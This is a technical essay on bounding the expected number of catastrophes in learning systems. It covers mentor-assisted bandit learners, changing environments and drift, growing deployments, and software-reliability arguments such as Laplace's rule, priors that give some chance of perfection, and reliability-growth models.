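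The payoff in a round is the reward, which lies between 0 and 1, minus the risk of catastrophe divided by a tolerance τ, which might be as small as 10⁻²⁰. Dividing by such a small number can make the losses very large, and minimising them directly would normally give a regret bound proportional to 1/τ. The learner therefore works with a version of the problem that caps the loss, and it checks the most dangerous actions every time so that the cap does not hide their risk. With high probability, both its regret and its number of checks over T rounds are of order T^(5/6), whatever the value of τ.

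This low regret limits the number of catastrophes, but not to a fixed total. Because one action is always safe, the best action has a total payoff of at least zero. The learner's total payoff is therefore at least minus its regret. Its rewards add up to at most T, so its risks can add up to at most

τ × (T + regret).

With τ = 10⁻²⁰, the limit on expected catastrophes is about 10⁻⁸ over a trillion rounds, if we ignore the small chance that the regret bound fails. It reaches 1 after about 10²⁰ rounds.

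The risk can grow in proportion to T. Suppose the safe action has a reward of 0, and another has a reward of 1 and a risk of τ/2. The second action's payoff is 1/2, so a learner with low regret takes it nearly every time, and the expected number of catastrophes is about τT/2. No positive τ makes the total finite in this example. The number is still negligible for any realistic run, which may matter more to a designer than a finite total.

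### Mistaken, slow and absent mentors

The threshold learner caused no catastrophes because its mentor was always right. If each answer were instead wrong with probability 0.001, the expected number of catastrophes, counting only harm in the round of the question, would be about 0.027 in a million rounds and 0.054 in a trillion, and it would grow without limit. It becomes finite if the mentor's error rate falls like 1/ln² t, because the learner asks with probability of about 2/t, and 2/(t ln² t) is summable. With one-dimensional inputs, the 2024 algorithm asks in a share of rounds that falls only like T^(−1/6), so its mentor would have to improve much faster, with an error rate that falls faster than t^(−5/6).

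Wrong answers from the mentor also do lasting damage. If one misplaces the boundary by 0.0005, the threshold learner treats inputs in that stretch as settled and mislabels every later one without asking. It then causes about 500 catastrophes per million rounds, unless somebody corrects the error. Occasional random questions about apparently settled inputs would expose the mistake, but the learner would have to ask more often.

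A learner may be safer asking its mentor "What would you do?" than "Is my plan safe?" Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who monitors an agent may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions.

Both models by Plaut and his co-authors assume that the learner receives the mentor's answer before acting. A program that reviews loan applications can wait for a reply, but a self-driving car at high speed may have no safe way to wait. If the delay could lead to a catastrophe, that risk counts towards the total.

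The mentor must also stay available and attentive indefinitely. After a million rounds, the threshold learner waits about another million on average before its next question. The 2024 algorithm has the opposite problem of asking too many questions. Even with one-dimensional inputs, the leading term in its number of questions over a trillion rounds is 10 billion, which would take a single mentor more than 300 years to answer at one per second. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available, and that in high dimensions the number of questions grows only slightly more slowly than the number of rounds. They suggest that existing data could reduce the number of questions, and that learners might also learn from bad but not catastrophic experiences, as people do after food poisoning.

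The distance check can also fail. Two patients may look almost identical in the recorded data even though one has an allergy that makes the usual drug dangerous. Plaut and colleagues reply that a suitable description of the patients would place them far apart, and that the learner needs only the distances, not the description. But their proof assumes the learner measures those distances perfectly, and reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs remains a major open problem.

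If the distances don't reflect the allergy, the random questions still limit how often the learner departs from the mentor's policy, provided the known class contains that policy. For one-dimensional inputs, the leading term of this limit is about 10,000 departures in a trillion rounds. But without a reliable distance check, each departure could be a catastrophe, and the number of departures grows without bound as the horizon gets longer.

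## Environments that keep changing and deployments that grow

A mentor's answer is useful later only if it stays correct. Most of the guarantees so far assume that the right action in a given situation never changes.

Suppose a delivery robot must cross a river by one of two bridges in every round. Each flood has a 2% chance of weakening one bridge. Either bridge is equally likely to be the weakened one, and the damage is not visible. A weakened bridge collapses when the robot next crosses it, which we count as a survivable catastrophe. Maintenance crews restore both bridges before the next flood.

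The robot's first choice after a flood is a guess, so the chance of a collapse is 1% whatever it has learned. It can then avoid further risk until the next flood by staying on that bridge if it held, or switching if it collapsed. With one flood every 10,000 rounds, the expected number of collapses is 1 over a million rounds and 1,000 over a billion.

The same holds for any learner if each change has a chance of at least c > 0 of causing a catastrophe, given everything that happened before it. After J changes, the expected number of catastrophes is at least cJ. If the changes never stop, the conditional risks add up to infinity, so by Lévy's result there are almost surely infinitely many catastrophes. If the first catastrophe ends the run, the chance of surviving J changes is at most (1 − c)^J. For the robot, that is 37% after 100 floods and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

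This argument requires every option open to the learner to carry the risk. If a robot could stay at home after each flood, it could avoid ever causing a collapse, but it would then make no deliveries.

### When the sum over changes is finite

Let r_j be the probability that change j happens and at least one catastrophe follows before the next change. Let r_0 be the probability of a catastrophe before the first change. If no stretch between changes can contain more than M catastrophes, then

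r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + … ≤ E[N] ≤ M × (r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + …).

So E[N] is finite exactly when the sum of the r_j is finite. A learner with k actions can ensure M = k by abandoning each action after one catastrophe until the next change. Without such a limit, the left-hand inequality still holds, so a finite sum is necessary for E[N] to be finite but may not be enough.

The sum is finite if the expected number of changes is finite. Certainty that the changes will eventually stop isn't enough, because their number can be finite in every run but infinite on average. In that case, if each change has at least a chance c of causing a catastrophe, E[N] is infinite, as in the shared-draw example.

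The expected number of catastrophes can also stay finite when changes go on forever, if their risks shrink fast enough. If engineers strengthen the bridges so that flood j causes a collapse with probability 0.01/j², the expected total is about 0.016. If each flood instead keeps adding 0.01, the total grows without limit even when floods become rarer. With floods only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, there are 19 in the first million rounds and 39 in the first trillion, so the expected total rises from 0.19 to 0.39 between those points.

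The remaining possibility is a warning before harm. Suppose a gauge detects a weakened bridge 99 times out of 100. The risk per flood falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, but the sum over endless floods is still infinite. For the sum to be finite, the warning system must either never miss or improve so quickly that its probabilities of missing have a finite sum.

### New situations and new rules

A learner may meet situations it has never seen even when the right action in each situation stays the same. The mentor guarantee of Plaut and colleagues covers such cases because the mentor's policy is fixed. The risks of actions may also vary from round to round, but they point out that the fixed policy and local generalisation together limit this variation. For example, advice from round 10 must still be nearly as good for a similar input in round one million.

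A flood breaks this assumption because the robot faces the same crossing as before, but the right choice may now be the opposite one. Better measurements can sometimes restore it. If each input includes reliable gauge readings for both bridges, a weakened bridge changes the input, and the rule "take a bridge whose gauge reads normal" stays correct through every flood.

Adding the date to the input is less helpful. If the rule can change on any date, the class of possible rules contains every sequence of left and right choices. This class has infinite Littlestone dimension, and an opponent can make the learner wrong in every round. A learner that relies on similarity between inputs would also have to keep asking, because its old answers would become less similar to new inputs as time passed.

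### Tracking a rule that drifts

*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies prediction with full feedback when the correct rule can change slightly in every round. The inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The drift Δ_t is the largest allowed probability that the correct rules for rounds t−1 and t disagree on a random input.

The learner must decide how far back to trust its data. Suppose that the drift is a constant Δ and the class has VC dimension d. With the latest m examples, the error from having too little data is of order d/m, up to a logarithm, while the error from outdated data is of order mΔ. The two are equal when m is √(d/Δ), which gives a total error of order

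√(dΔ).

For d = 10 and a drift of one in a million, the best window is about 3,000 examples. The error is of order 0.003, or about 3,000 mistakes in a million rounds if we ignore constants. More data doesn't help, because older examples are out of date.

David Helmbold and Philip Long began this line of research in the early 1990s, and Peter Bartlett and co-authors later generalised it. Helmbold and Long also proved a lower bound, as Hanneke and colleagues recount. For classes such as linear separators in n dimensions, no learner can guarantee an error below √(nΔ)/e² in a given round, where e ≈ 2.718. With n = 10 and the same drift Δ, the bound is about 0.0004.

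The hardest sequence of rules may be different for each round, so this bound alone doesn't establish an infinite total for any one sequence, but another construction by Hanneke and colleagues does. The inputs are points on a circle, and a line through the centre separates the two labels. In each round a coin toss decides whether the line turns clockwise or anticlockwise, by an angle that changes the labels of a share Δ_t of the points. For inputs near the line, the label depends on a toss the learner hasn't seen, so the learner's chance of a mistake is at least Δ_t (or 1/2, if Δ_t is larger), whatever happened before.

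Hanneke and colleagues use this to show that a learner can make the share of rounds with a mistake go to zero if and only if the total drift over T rounds grows more slowly than T. Making only finitely many mistakes requires much less drift. If the Δ_t have an infinite sum, so do the conditional risks, and Lévy's result implies that there are almost surely infinitely many mistakes. This holds for almost every sequence of tosses, even if we fix the sequence in advance. With Δ_t = 1/t, for example, the share of rounds with a mistake can go to zero although the number of mistakes is infinite. A finite total drift doesn't guarantee finitely many mistakes, since a learner can make infinitely many when the line never moves.

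Drift keeps a learner asking for labels even if it asks only when they seem useful. For linear separators under uniform inputs and steady drift, Hanneke and colleagues describe an efficient learner that requests labels in a fraction of rounds of order √(dΔ), up to logarithmic factors. A mentor would therefore have to answer questions at a steady rate.

Noise in the labels makes tracking harder. For labels that are wrong with probability at most η, *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) gives an error bound of η plus a term of order Δ^(1/3)/γ, where Δ is the drift and γ is the margin between the inputs and the boundary. With a drift of one in a million and a margin of 0.1, the second term is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

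### Bandits whose rewards change

In a bandit problem, the learner sees only the result of the action it takes, so it may not notice a change. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, prove that efficiency in a fixed environment makes a learner slow to notice changes. They divide a run of T rounds into equal periods and make a bad action the best one during a randomly chosen period. If the learner's expected regret is R when nothing changes, then for a broad range of R, its expected regret in the changed problem is at least a constant times T/R.

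A learner with logarithmic regret in the fixed problem can therefore have regret of order T/ln T after two changes. No learner can keep its regret below order √T in both problems. This is because the learner has too few recent results from the action that improved. In the earlier example with success rates of 0.5 and 0.4, an efficient learner takes the worse action about 50 ln T times, so near round 500,000 it tries that action about once every 10,000 rounds.

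Old evidence can also lead a learner to keep choosing an action that has become bad. Garivier and Moulines simulated three actions over 10,000 rounds. The third action's success rate rose from 0.4 to 0.9 in round 3,000 and fell back to 0.4 in round 5,000, while the best alternative stayed at 0.5. A standard learner, UCB-1, detected the improvement quickly because it had tried the third action only a few times. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the alternative because it had accumulated 2,000 rounds of good results. If the fall in success had come with a risk of catastrophe, the learner would have been exposed to that risk throughout the delay.

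A learner that uses only its most recent results reacts faster but estimates less accurately. When changes arrive at a fixed rate r per round, Garivier and Moulines recommend a window of fixed length and obtain a bound on wrong choices of order

T × √(r ln(1/r)).

With one change every 10,000 rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the window is about 600 rounds long and the bound is about 3% of all rounds, leaving out constants.

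Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the total change V in average rewards over the run instead of the number of changes. They prove that regret with K actions is at least of order

(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

For a million rounds and V = 1, the construction has about 100 batches of 10,000 rounds. Each batch starts with a random draw of the best action, whose advantage of about 0.01 is too small for a learner to identify it reliably before the batch ends. The regret is of order 10,000, or 1% of the maximum, yet the learner chooses wrongly in a large share of rounds. If wrong choices also carry a small risk of catastrophe that doesn't affect rewards, regret greatly understates the danger. When V grows in proportion to T, so does regret.

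Even a learner that knows when each change happens has to relearn afterwards. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) show in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* that with A actions and N changes over T rounds, regret is at least of order AN ln(T/N) in some problems of fixed difficulty. Across problems of every difficulty, the worst-case regret is at least of order √(ANT). They suspect that the logarithmic bound is too optimistic, because its proof lets the learner know when the changes happen.

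When the environment changes, the logarithmic bound applies separately to each stretch between changes, and the results add up. Suppose a million rounds are divided into 100 stretches of 10,000. One action succeeds half the time and the other 40% of the time, and the learner must find out again in each stretch which is which. By the Lai–Robbins figure, it takes the worse action about 50 ln(10,000) = 460 times per stretch, or 46,000 times in total. If the worse action has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each time, about 460 catastrophes are expected, compared with 7 when nothing changes.

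### Why probing cannot fade

A learner that always uses one action can notice when that action gets worse. But if another action gets better, the results of the first may not change, so the learner has to try the other action to find out, unless some outside signal reveals the improvement.

Suppose the learner tries an unused action with probability 1/t in round t. If that action improves just after round one million, the learner has a 50% chance of still not having tried it by round two million. As the probability of trying the action falls, the average delay grows without limit. To keep the average delay at 10,000 rounds or less throughout an endless run, the learner must keep trying the action at least about once every 10,000 rounds. If the action is still dangerous, with a 1% chance of catastrophe per try, trying it once every 10,000 rounds adds one expected catastrophe every million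 rounds.

The best probing rate depends on how often changes occur. Suppose there are N changes in T rounds, one probe detects a change, and each probe and each round of delay adds one unit of loss. Probing in a share ε of rounds adds a loss of εT, and the delays add N/ε. The total loss is smallest at ε = √(N/T), where it equals 2√(NT). With 100 changes in a million rounds, the best rate is 1% of rounds, for a total loss of 20,000 units.

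Huang and colleagues build this kind of probing into a general method. The learner tries every action at regular intervals, and when a statistical test detects a change in any of them, the learner discards its data and starts again. Their analysis requires changes to be far enough apart for the test to detect each one. Detection can be very slow. Huang and colleagues report that the test in MASTER, a well-known general method, would not trigger in runs shorter than 143 billion rounds.

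Some learners probe less while conditions are stable. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) describes a learner that gradually lowers its probing rate after each restart and raises it again when it detects a change. If the rate is 1/√s in the s-th round after a restart, for example, a stretch of 10,000 rounds includes about 200 probes, and the learner then takes about 100 rounds on average to probe after the next change. Although the rate falls within each stretch, the learner still probes in about 2% of all rounds if changes keep coming at this pace.

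Choosing probes more carefully helps too. In *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026), a learner that favoured actions with stronger evidence of change detected about 6–24% more changes than one that probed equally often but tried the actions in a fixed order. In *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2025), Veness, Hutter and colleagues instead use Bayesian inference to weigh many possible restart schedules. They note that no method can work for all patterns of change, since the changes may come too fast for the learner to use what it discovers.

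A designer who cares more about avoiding catastrophes than earning reward may decide not to let the learner probe alternatives at all. The learner may then miss improvements and earn less reward, but this does no harm as long as its trusted action stays safe. If that action becomes unsafe, the learner must switch to an alternative whose current condition it hasn't checked.

### Problems in which the best learner never settles

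*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) describes problems in which the best agents never stop learning. The definition starts from a set of basic behaviours, called a basis. For a neural network, the basis might contain one behaviour for every setting of the weights. One can view a learning agent as switching between these behaviours in response to its history.

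An agent reaches the basis if, after at least one possible history, it acts like a single member of the basis forever. A problem is an instance of continual reinforcement learning if none of the best-performing agents ever reaches the basis. Whether a problem qualifies therefore depends on the basis as well as the environment.

Abel and colleagues give an example in which the environment switches at random between several hidden tasks, with probability 0.001 per step. Each task has a different best policy, so any agent that settles on one policy does badly after a switch. They compared two versions of Q-learning, a standard method, on ten such tasks. The version that kept updating at a constant rate earned more reward than the version whose updates shrank to zero.

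There are about 1,000 switches in a million steps, so a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per switch adds one expected catastrophe. Exploration could add far more, because both versions chose a random action in 15% of steps. If one action in four were dangerous and carried a 1% risk of catastrophe each time, random choices alone would add about 375 expected catastrophes over the same period.

An agent can keep learning without repeating dangerous actions, for instance by switching between safe policies, but the definition doesn't require this. The long-run average reward, a common measure of performance, may not show whether an agent keeps repeating dangerous actions. If each catastrophe reduces the reward by a limited amount, a risk that falls like 1/t has no effect on the average. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) treats the performance measure of Abel and colleagues as the risk-neutral case of a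 broader assessment of risk.

### More decisions between updates

Deployments often grow, and many copies of a system may act before it next learns anything. Let k_t be the number of copies that each make one decision between update t − 1 and update t, and let p_t now be the risk in each of those decisions. The expected total is

E[N] = k_1p_1 + k_2p_2 + k_3p_3 + …

The expected number of failures at step t is the number of copies times the risk per copy, even if the copies always fail together. If the number of copies grows like t, a risk of 1/t² per copy is no longer low enough to keep the expected total finite, because the expected number of failures at step t is then proportional to t × 1/t² = 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite.

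| Risk per decision | Copies | Expected catastrophes after 1,000 updates | Over an unlimited run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 1 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 1/t² | 1,000 | 1,644 | 1,645 |
| 1/t² | √t | 2.55 | 2.61 |
| 1/t² | t | 7.5 | infinite |
| 1/t³ | t | 1.64 | 1.64 |

(For √t copies the table uses the exact value, although a real deployment would have to round it.)

The total risk is the same whether we count by decision or by day. If the t-th decision has a risk of 1/t², the risks add up to about 1.645 no matter how many decisions the system makes each day, because grouping positive terms doesn't change their sum. The total does depend on how many decisions the system makes without learning from the earlier ones.

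Suppose a system makes one decision on the first day and twice as many each day after that. It updates only overnight, and each decision on day n has a 1/n² risk of catastrophe. After 20 days it has made about a million decisions, and the expected number of catastrophes is about 2,970.

This example assumes that the system learns no more from an update after a busy day than from one after a quiet day. If the copies pool their experience, the risk per decision may depend on the total number of past decisions, n. If that risk is 1/n², a day with about n new decisions adds about 1/n expected catastrophes. Since n doubles every day, the expected total is finite.

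More generally, suppose that the risk is proportional to 1/n^a and that the number of new decisions the copies make between updates is at most M times the number they have already made. Waiting for the next update then multiplies the risk of any decision by at most (1 + M)^a, so a finite sum of risks stays finite. The sum could become infinite only if the ratio of new decisions to past ones had no upper limit. For example, if a system with n past decisions has a risk of 1/n² per decision and makes n² new decisions before the next update, each period adds one expected catastrophe. Starting from 10 past decisions, it would make 100 new ones, then 12,100, then about 149 million.

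Pooling is less effective if the copies all meet the same situations, since a thousand copies may then learn little more than one. They are also exposed to the same changes. If a change has a 1% chance of making their usual action fatal, and a thousand copies act before the next update, the expected number of catastrophes is 10, but either all thousand fail or none do. If one copy acts first while the others wait for the result, the expected number falls to 0.01, provided the danger is certain to show on the first try.

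### Warnings, simulations and safe defaults

The per-change argument applies only to changes that can cause harm without warning. Operators can catch other changes by monitoring the trusted action while the system uses it, if the change affects something measurable, such as a motor's temperature, before it becomes dangerous. If the first visible sign is a catastrophe, monitoring can only prevent later ones. The speed of detection also matters. If a change raises the risk to 1% per round and the monitor needs 50 rounds to detect it, there is a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe in the meantime.

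Operators could recognize a danger earlier from near misses. Plaut and colleagues allow that a system may sometimes detect "close calls". Suppose that a dangerous action causes ten near misses for every catastrophe, in random order, and that the operators stop using it after the first event of either kind. That event is a catastrophe with probability 1/11, so the expected number of catastrophes per dangerous change falls from 1 to about 0.09. The expected total still grows without limit if dangerous changes never stop. The operators also have to assume that the ratio of near misses to catastrophes stays the same after each change.

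A system can rehearse an action in simulation before trying it in the real world, but this helps only if the simulator includes the relevant change in the environment. Somebody must discover that change and model it before the system acts. A simulator that reproduces 99% of dangerous changes lowers the risk per change a hundredfold. For the sum of the risks to be finite, the probability that the simulator omits a dangerous change would have to fall at a summable rate.

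Several papers from 2026 combine forecasting with stricter safety limits. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that constraints fixed at design time may be incomplete and may stop matching the environment as it changes. In experiments in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), fixed constraints led to fewer violations than unconstrained learning, and constraints that adapted to current and predicted conditions reduced violations further.

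*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) focuses on the period just after a change, when the system still follows a policy suited to the old conditions. The method forecasts how far conditions will shift and compares this with the shifts the learner recovered from in training. If the forecast shift is larger, the method lowers its limit on predicted risk. When the learner chooses an action that exceeds the limit, the method replaces it with the admissible action that has the lowest predicted risk, or with a cautious fallback if no action is admissible.

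He tested it in a simulated motorway merge where traffic conditions had a 50% chance of switching at every step. The main benefit was fewer violations shortly after a switch. The method assumes that the forecasts and risk predictions are good, and that future shifts resemble those in training. It also learns its limits from training runs that include violations, which is acceptable in a simulator but not when each violation does irreversible harm.

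Retreating to a safe default can reduce the risk per change to zero, but only if the system detects each change before any harm occurs and reaches the default safely, and the default remains safe after every change. For a vehicle, stopping at the roadside may meet these conditions on a quiet street but not on a motorway. If changes can happen in any round without notice, the system would have to stay in the default permanently.

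Changes are much easier to handle safely when they are announced, as with planned software updates. Suppose the threshold learner from the previous section discards its data after each announced change and asks its mentor again whenever it is unsure. If the mentor is always right about current conditions, the learner never causes a catastrophe. It asks about 18 questions on average in a stretch of 10,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, or 100 such stretches, it asks about 1,760 questions, compared with 27 if the threshold never moves.

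## What a record of past rounds can show

Suppose a system has completed a million rounds without a catastrophe, and its operators want to claim that the expected number of catastrophes over an unlimited future is finite. The record alone can't justify this, because whether that number is finite depends only on the risks in later rounds. Imagine two systems with independent rounds and the same risk in each of the first million. After that, the risk in round t is 1/t for one, which makes the expected number infinite, and 1/t² for the other, which makes it finite. Any record of the first million rounds is equally likely from both, so it gives no reason to favor one over the other. The same is true of a record of any finite length.

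To predict later rounds, the operators have to assume some connection between earlier and later rounds, which a change in the environment may break. Their conclusion can depend more on this assumption than on the record.

### Laplace's rule

The simplest assumption is that the risk q is unknown but the same in every round. Pierre-Simon Laplace, in the eighteenth century, treated all values of such a probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely in advance. The chance of n clean rounds is then the average of (1 − q)ⁿ over all q, which is 1/(n + 1). Dividing the chance of n + 1 clean rounds by the chance of n gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after n clean rounds the risk in the next one is

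1/(n + 2).

After 1,000 clean rounds, the predicted risk of failure in the next round is about 0.1%. If the clean rounds continue, the predicted risk in round t falls like 1/t, so its sum over all rounds is infinite. After n clean rounds, the chance of m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which tends to zero as m grows. After 1,000 clean rounds, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 but only a 0.1% chance of another million.

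The predicted risk falls because the operators learn more about q. The system itself does not improve. If catastrophes are survivable and nobody intervenes, the same q applies to all later rounds, so the expected number of catastrophes in the next m rounds is m/(n + 2). After 1,000 clean rounds, that is about 998 in the next million.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive a similar rule for continuous time. An observer with no prior knowledge who has seen t₀ hours without a failure should predict a chance of t₀/(t₀ + t) of another t hours without one. To predict an even chance of a further billion hours without a failure, the observer must already have seen a billion, which would take a single copy more than 100,000 years. Stronger prior beliefs can reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion then depends mostly on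 those beliefs. To conclude from 1,000 hours of tests that the median time to failure is a million hours, an assessor essentially has to believe it from the start.

Methods without priors have the same limitation. After n rounds without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence limit on a constant risk is about 3/n, and the sum of 3/n over all n is also infinite.

### A prior chance of zero risk

With a constant risk, the expected total is finite only if q is exactly zero. Laplace's prior gives that single value no probability, and no record can change this. Suppose an assessor instead gives it a prior probability θ and spreads the rest evenly over the other values. After n clean rounds, the probability that the risk is zero is

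θ / (θ + (1 − θ)/(n + 1)).

With θ = 0.1, the probability that the risk is zero rises to 55% after 10 clean rounds, 92% after 100 and 99.1% after 1,000. This is also the probability that the system will never fail, since any positive constant risk eventually leads to a failure. After 1,000 clean rounds, the predicted risk in the next round is about 9 in a million. If the clean rounds continue, the predicted risk falls like 9/n², which is summable.

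This chance of survival is high, but, as with the permanently faulty system, it doesn't make E[N] finite unless the operators shut the system down after its first catastrophe. If they do, the expected number of future catastrophes is at most 0.009, the remaining probability that q is positive.

The 99.1% also depends on the even spread over positive values. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that this choice is not cautious, although it looks so. It implies that a faulty system fails in half of its rounds on average, so most faulty systems would fail within the first few rounds. If a faulty system instead failed with probability 10⁻⁶ per round, it would very probably pass 1,000 rounds, and a clean record of that length would raise the probability of zero risk only from 10% to 10.01%.

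Strigini and Povyakalo therefore calculate the worst case for a given θ. They show that it occurs when all the remaining prior probability lies on a single positive value q. The chance of m further clean rounds is then

(θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ) / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ).

If q were large, the system would probably have failed already, and if it were tiny, the system would probably survive the next m rounds too. The value of q that gives the lowest chance of survival is therefore in between. For θ = 0.1 and 1,000 clean rounds, that value is about 0.0014, and the chance of surviving the next 1,000 rounds is 48%, compared with 99.6% under the even spread. The worst-case chance rises to 83% for θ = 0.5 and 97% for θ = 0.9.

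These guarantees weaken as the prediction extends further ahead. Over an endless future, the guaranteed chance of survival falls back to θ, and a clean record of any fixed length does not raise it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case predictions of failure-free operation over whole collections of inference problems.

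After a single failure, the probability that the risk is zero drops to 0. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as an advantage because it matches engineering practice. When a supposedly fault-free product fails, engineers normally withdraw it and look for the fault. The repaired version is a new product and needs a new prior.

### Where such a prior could come from

A justified prior probability that the risk is zero would be valuable for products that people use very often. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) gives the example of a critical system in a million cars, each of which makes 300 trips a year for ten years. Even if the system fails only once in a billion trips, the chance of no failure in the fleet over those ten years is about 5%. If an assessor could show a 90% probability that the software has no dangerous faults, the chance of no failure would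 be at least 90%.

They consider such a claim plausible for a program that compares one sensor reading with a threshold, or where a proof rules out a specific kind of failure. To quantify it, an assessor would need to know how many similar programs turned out to be fault-free, or how often similar proofs missed a fault. Bertolino and Strigini found that nobody was collecting such statistics.

Littlewood and Strigini are more sceptical that strong priors can be justified. Suppose a development method has succeeded in all of its 20 projects so far. Laplace's rule gives it a 21/22 chance (about 95%) of succeeding on the next one, and even this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones. Proofs don't remove the doubt, because they can contain errors and they apply to a formal description of the product, which may not match the real world.

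Years of trouble-free operation also can't prove that an old product was fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest a weaker claim, that the product's failure probability is probably close to zero. This can be enough for a product with a limited life. A constant risk of 10⁻¹² per round leaves a 99.9999% chance of surviving a million rounds, though the chance of survival falls toward zero as the number of rounds grows without limit.

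In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, published two decades after their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued that good development practice is evidence for a probability of perfection, not for any particular failure rate. They complained that there was still no record of how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. They also reported that some respected practitioners reject probabilities for design faults as a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because available methods did not produce "results in which confidence can be placed".

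Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. They count it as a benefit if a probabilistic argument shows that there is little reason for confidence before deployment.

A high probability of perfection also doesn't indicate how bad an imperfect system would be. Bertolino and Strigini mention the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which went into service with a fault that was certain to make the mission fail and that one realistic test would have revealed.

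### Models in which the failure rate falls

A constant risk is a poor model for a system that improves after each failure. Software engineers use reliability-growth models for such systems. In the model that Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published in 1979, the expected number of failures by time t is

a(1 − exp(−bt)).

The failure rate declines exponentially, and the expected total over an unlimited run is a. John Musa and Okumoto later proposed a model in which the expected number grows logarithmically. We can write it as

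k ln(1 + t/c).

Its failure rate is k/(c + t), which eventually falls like 1/t, so the expected total is infinite.

The Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto models can be almost impossible to distinguish using data. The table uses a = 100 and b = 0.001 per hour for Goel–Okumoto, and k = 62 and c = 565 hours for Musa–Okumoto.

| Hours of operation | Expected failures, Goel–Okumoto | Expected failures, Musa–Okumoto |
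|---|---|---|
| 250 | 22.1 | 22.7 |
| 500 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| 1,000 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 182 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 464 |

Throughout the first 1,000 hours, the predictions differ by less than one failure. Both models treat the number of failures as a Poisson variable, so chance alone typically shifts a count with an average of 63 by about 8. An engineer with 1,000 hours of data therefore has almost no evidence about which model is right.

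The difference can come from how often individual faults cause failures. Suppose a fault causes failures at rate λ and engineers remove it as soon as it first causes one. The fault is still present at time t with probability exp(−λt), so it adds λ exp(−λt) to the expected failure rate. If the number of faults is a and each has rate b, the expected number of failures follows the Goel–Okumoto formula exactly.

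Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, also consider faults whose rates are spread over many orders of magnitude, with about 2.3k faults in each tenfold range, where k is a constant. The combined failure rate after running for time t is then k/t. If the range extends down to zero, there are infinitely many faults and the expected number of failures grows logarithmically without bound. If it stops at some lowest rate, the expected number is finite, but it levels off only after the system has run long enough to expose the rarest faults, which may take a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

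They also analyse test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total execution time grew by a factor of 11.7, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew only by a factor of 3.7, so the failure rate was falling roughly as 1/√t. If that continued forever, the expected total number of failures would be infinite. If the number of faults is finite, the rate must eventually fall faster, but the data don't show when.

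Littlewood and Strigini report that no single growth model is accurate in all cases, and that nobody can tell in advance which will suit a given product. Engineers can apply several models and compare each one's past predictions with what happened next. This often gives accurate near-term forecasts of modest levels of reliability. It cannot show whether the total is finite, because models that differ on that point can make the same predictions about every failure that anyone has time to observe.

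### A worst-case rate for finitely many faults

If the number of faults is known, a useful bound follows without any assumption about how their rates are spread. Let F be that number. (Bishop and Bloomfield call it N, which here stands for the total number of catastrophes.) A fault with a high rate has probably gone by time t, while one with a very low rate adds little to the risk. The contribution λ exp(−λt) is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718. The expected failure rate at time t is therefore at most

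F/(et).

After 1,000 hours of operation, ten faults can cause at most about 0.0037 expected failures per hour, or one every 272 hours. After a million hours, the limit falls to about 3.7 expected failures per million hours.

The sum of this bound over time is infinite, even though the total number of failures can never exceed F, since each fault causes only one. For ten faults, adding up the bound from hour 1 to hour one million gives about 51 failures, five times the true maximum. As with the worst-case error bounds for prediction, the worst case is different at different times. Ten faults with λ = 0.001 reach the bound at 1,000 hours, but at 10,000 hours the bound is about 800 times their expected failure rate.

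*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) extends the argument to the chance of survival. Suppose a system starts with one fault and runs for a time T, and engineers remove the fault if it shows up. Let x be the probability that the fault stays hidden for that time. The probability that it then causes a failure in a second period of the same length is x(1 − x), which is at most 1/4. The system therefore has at least a 75% chance of surviving the second period, compared with 50% under Laplace's rule.

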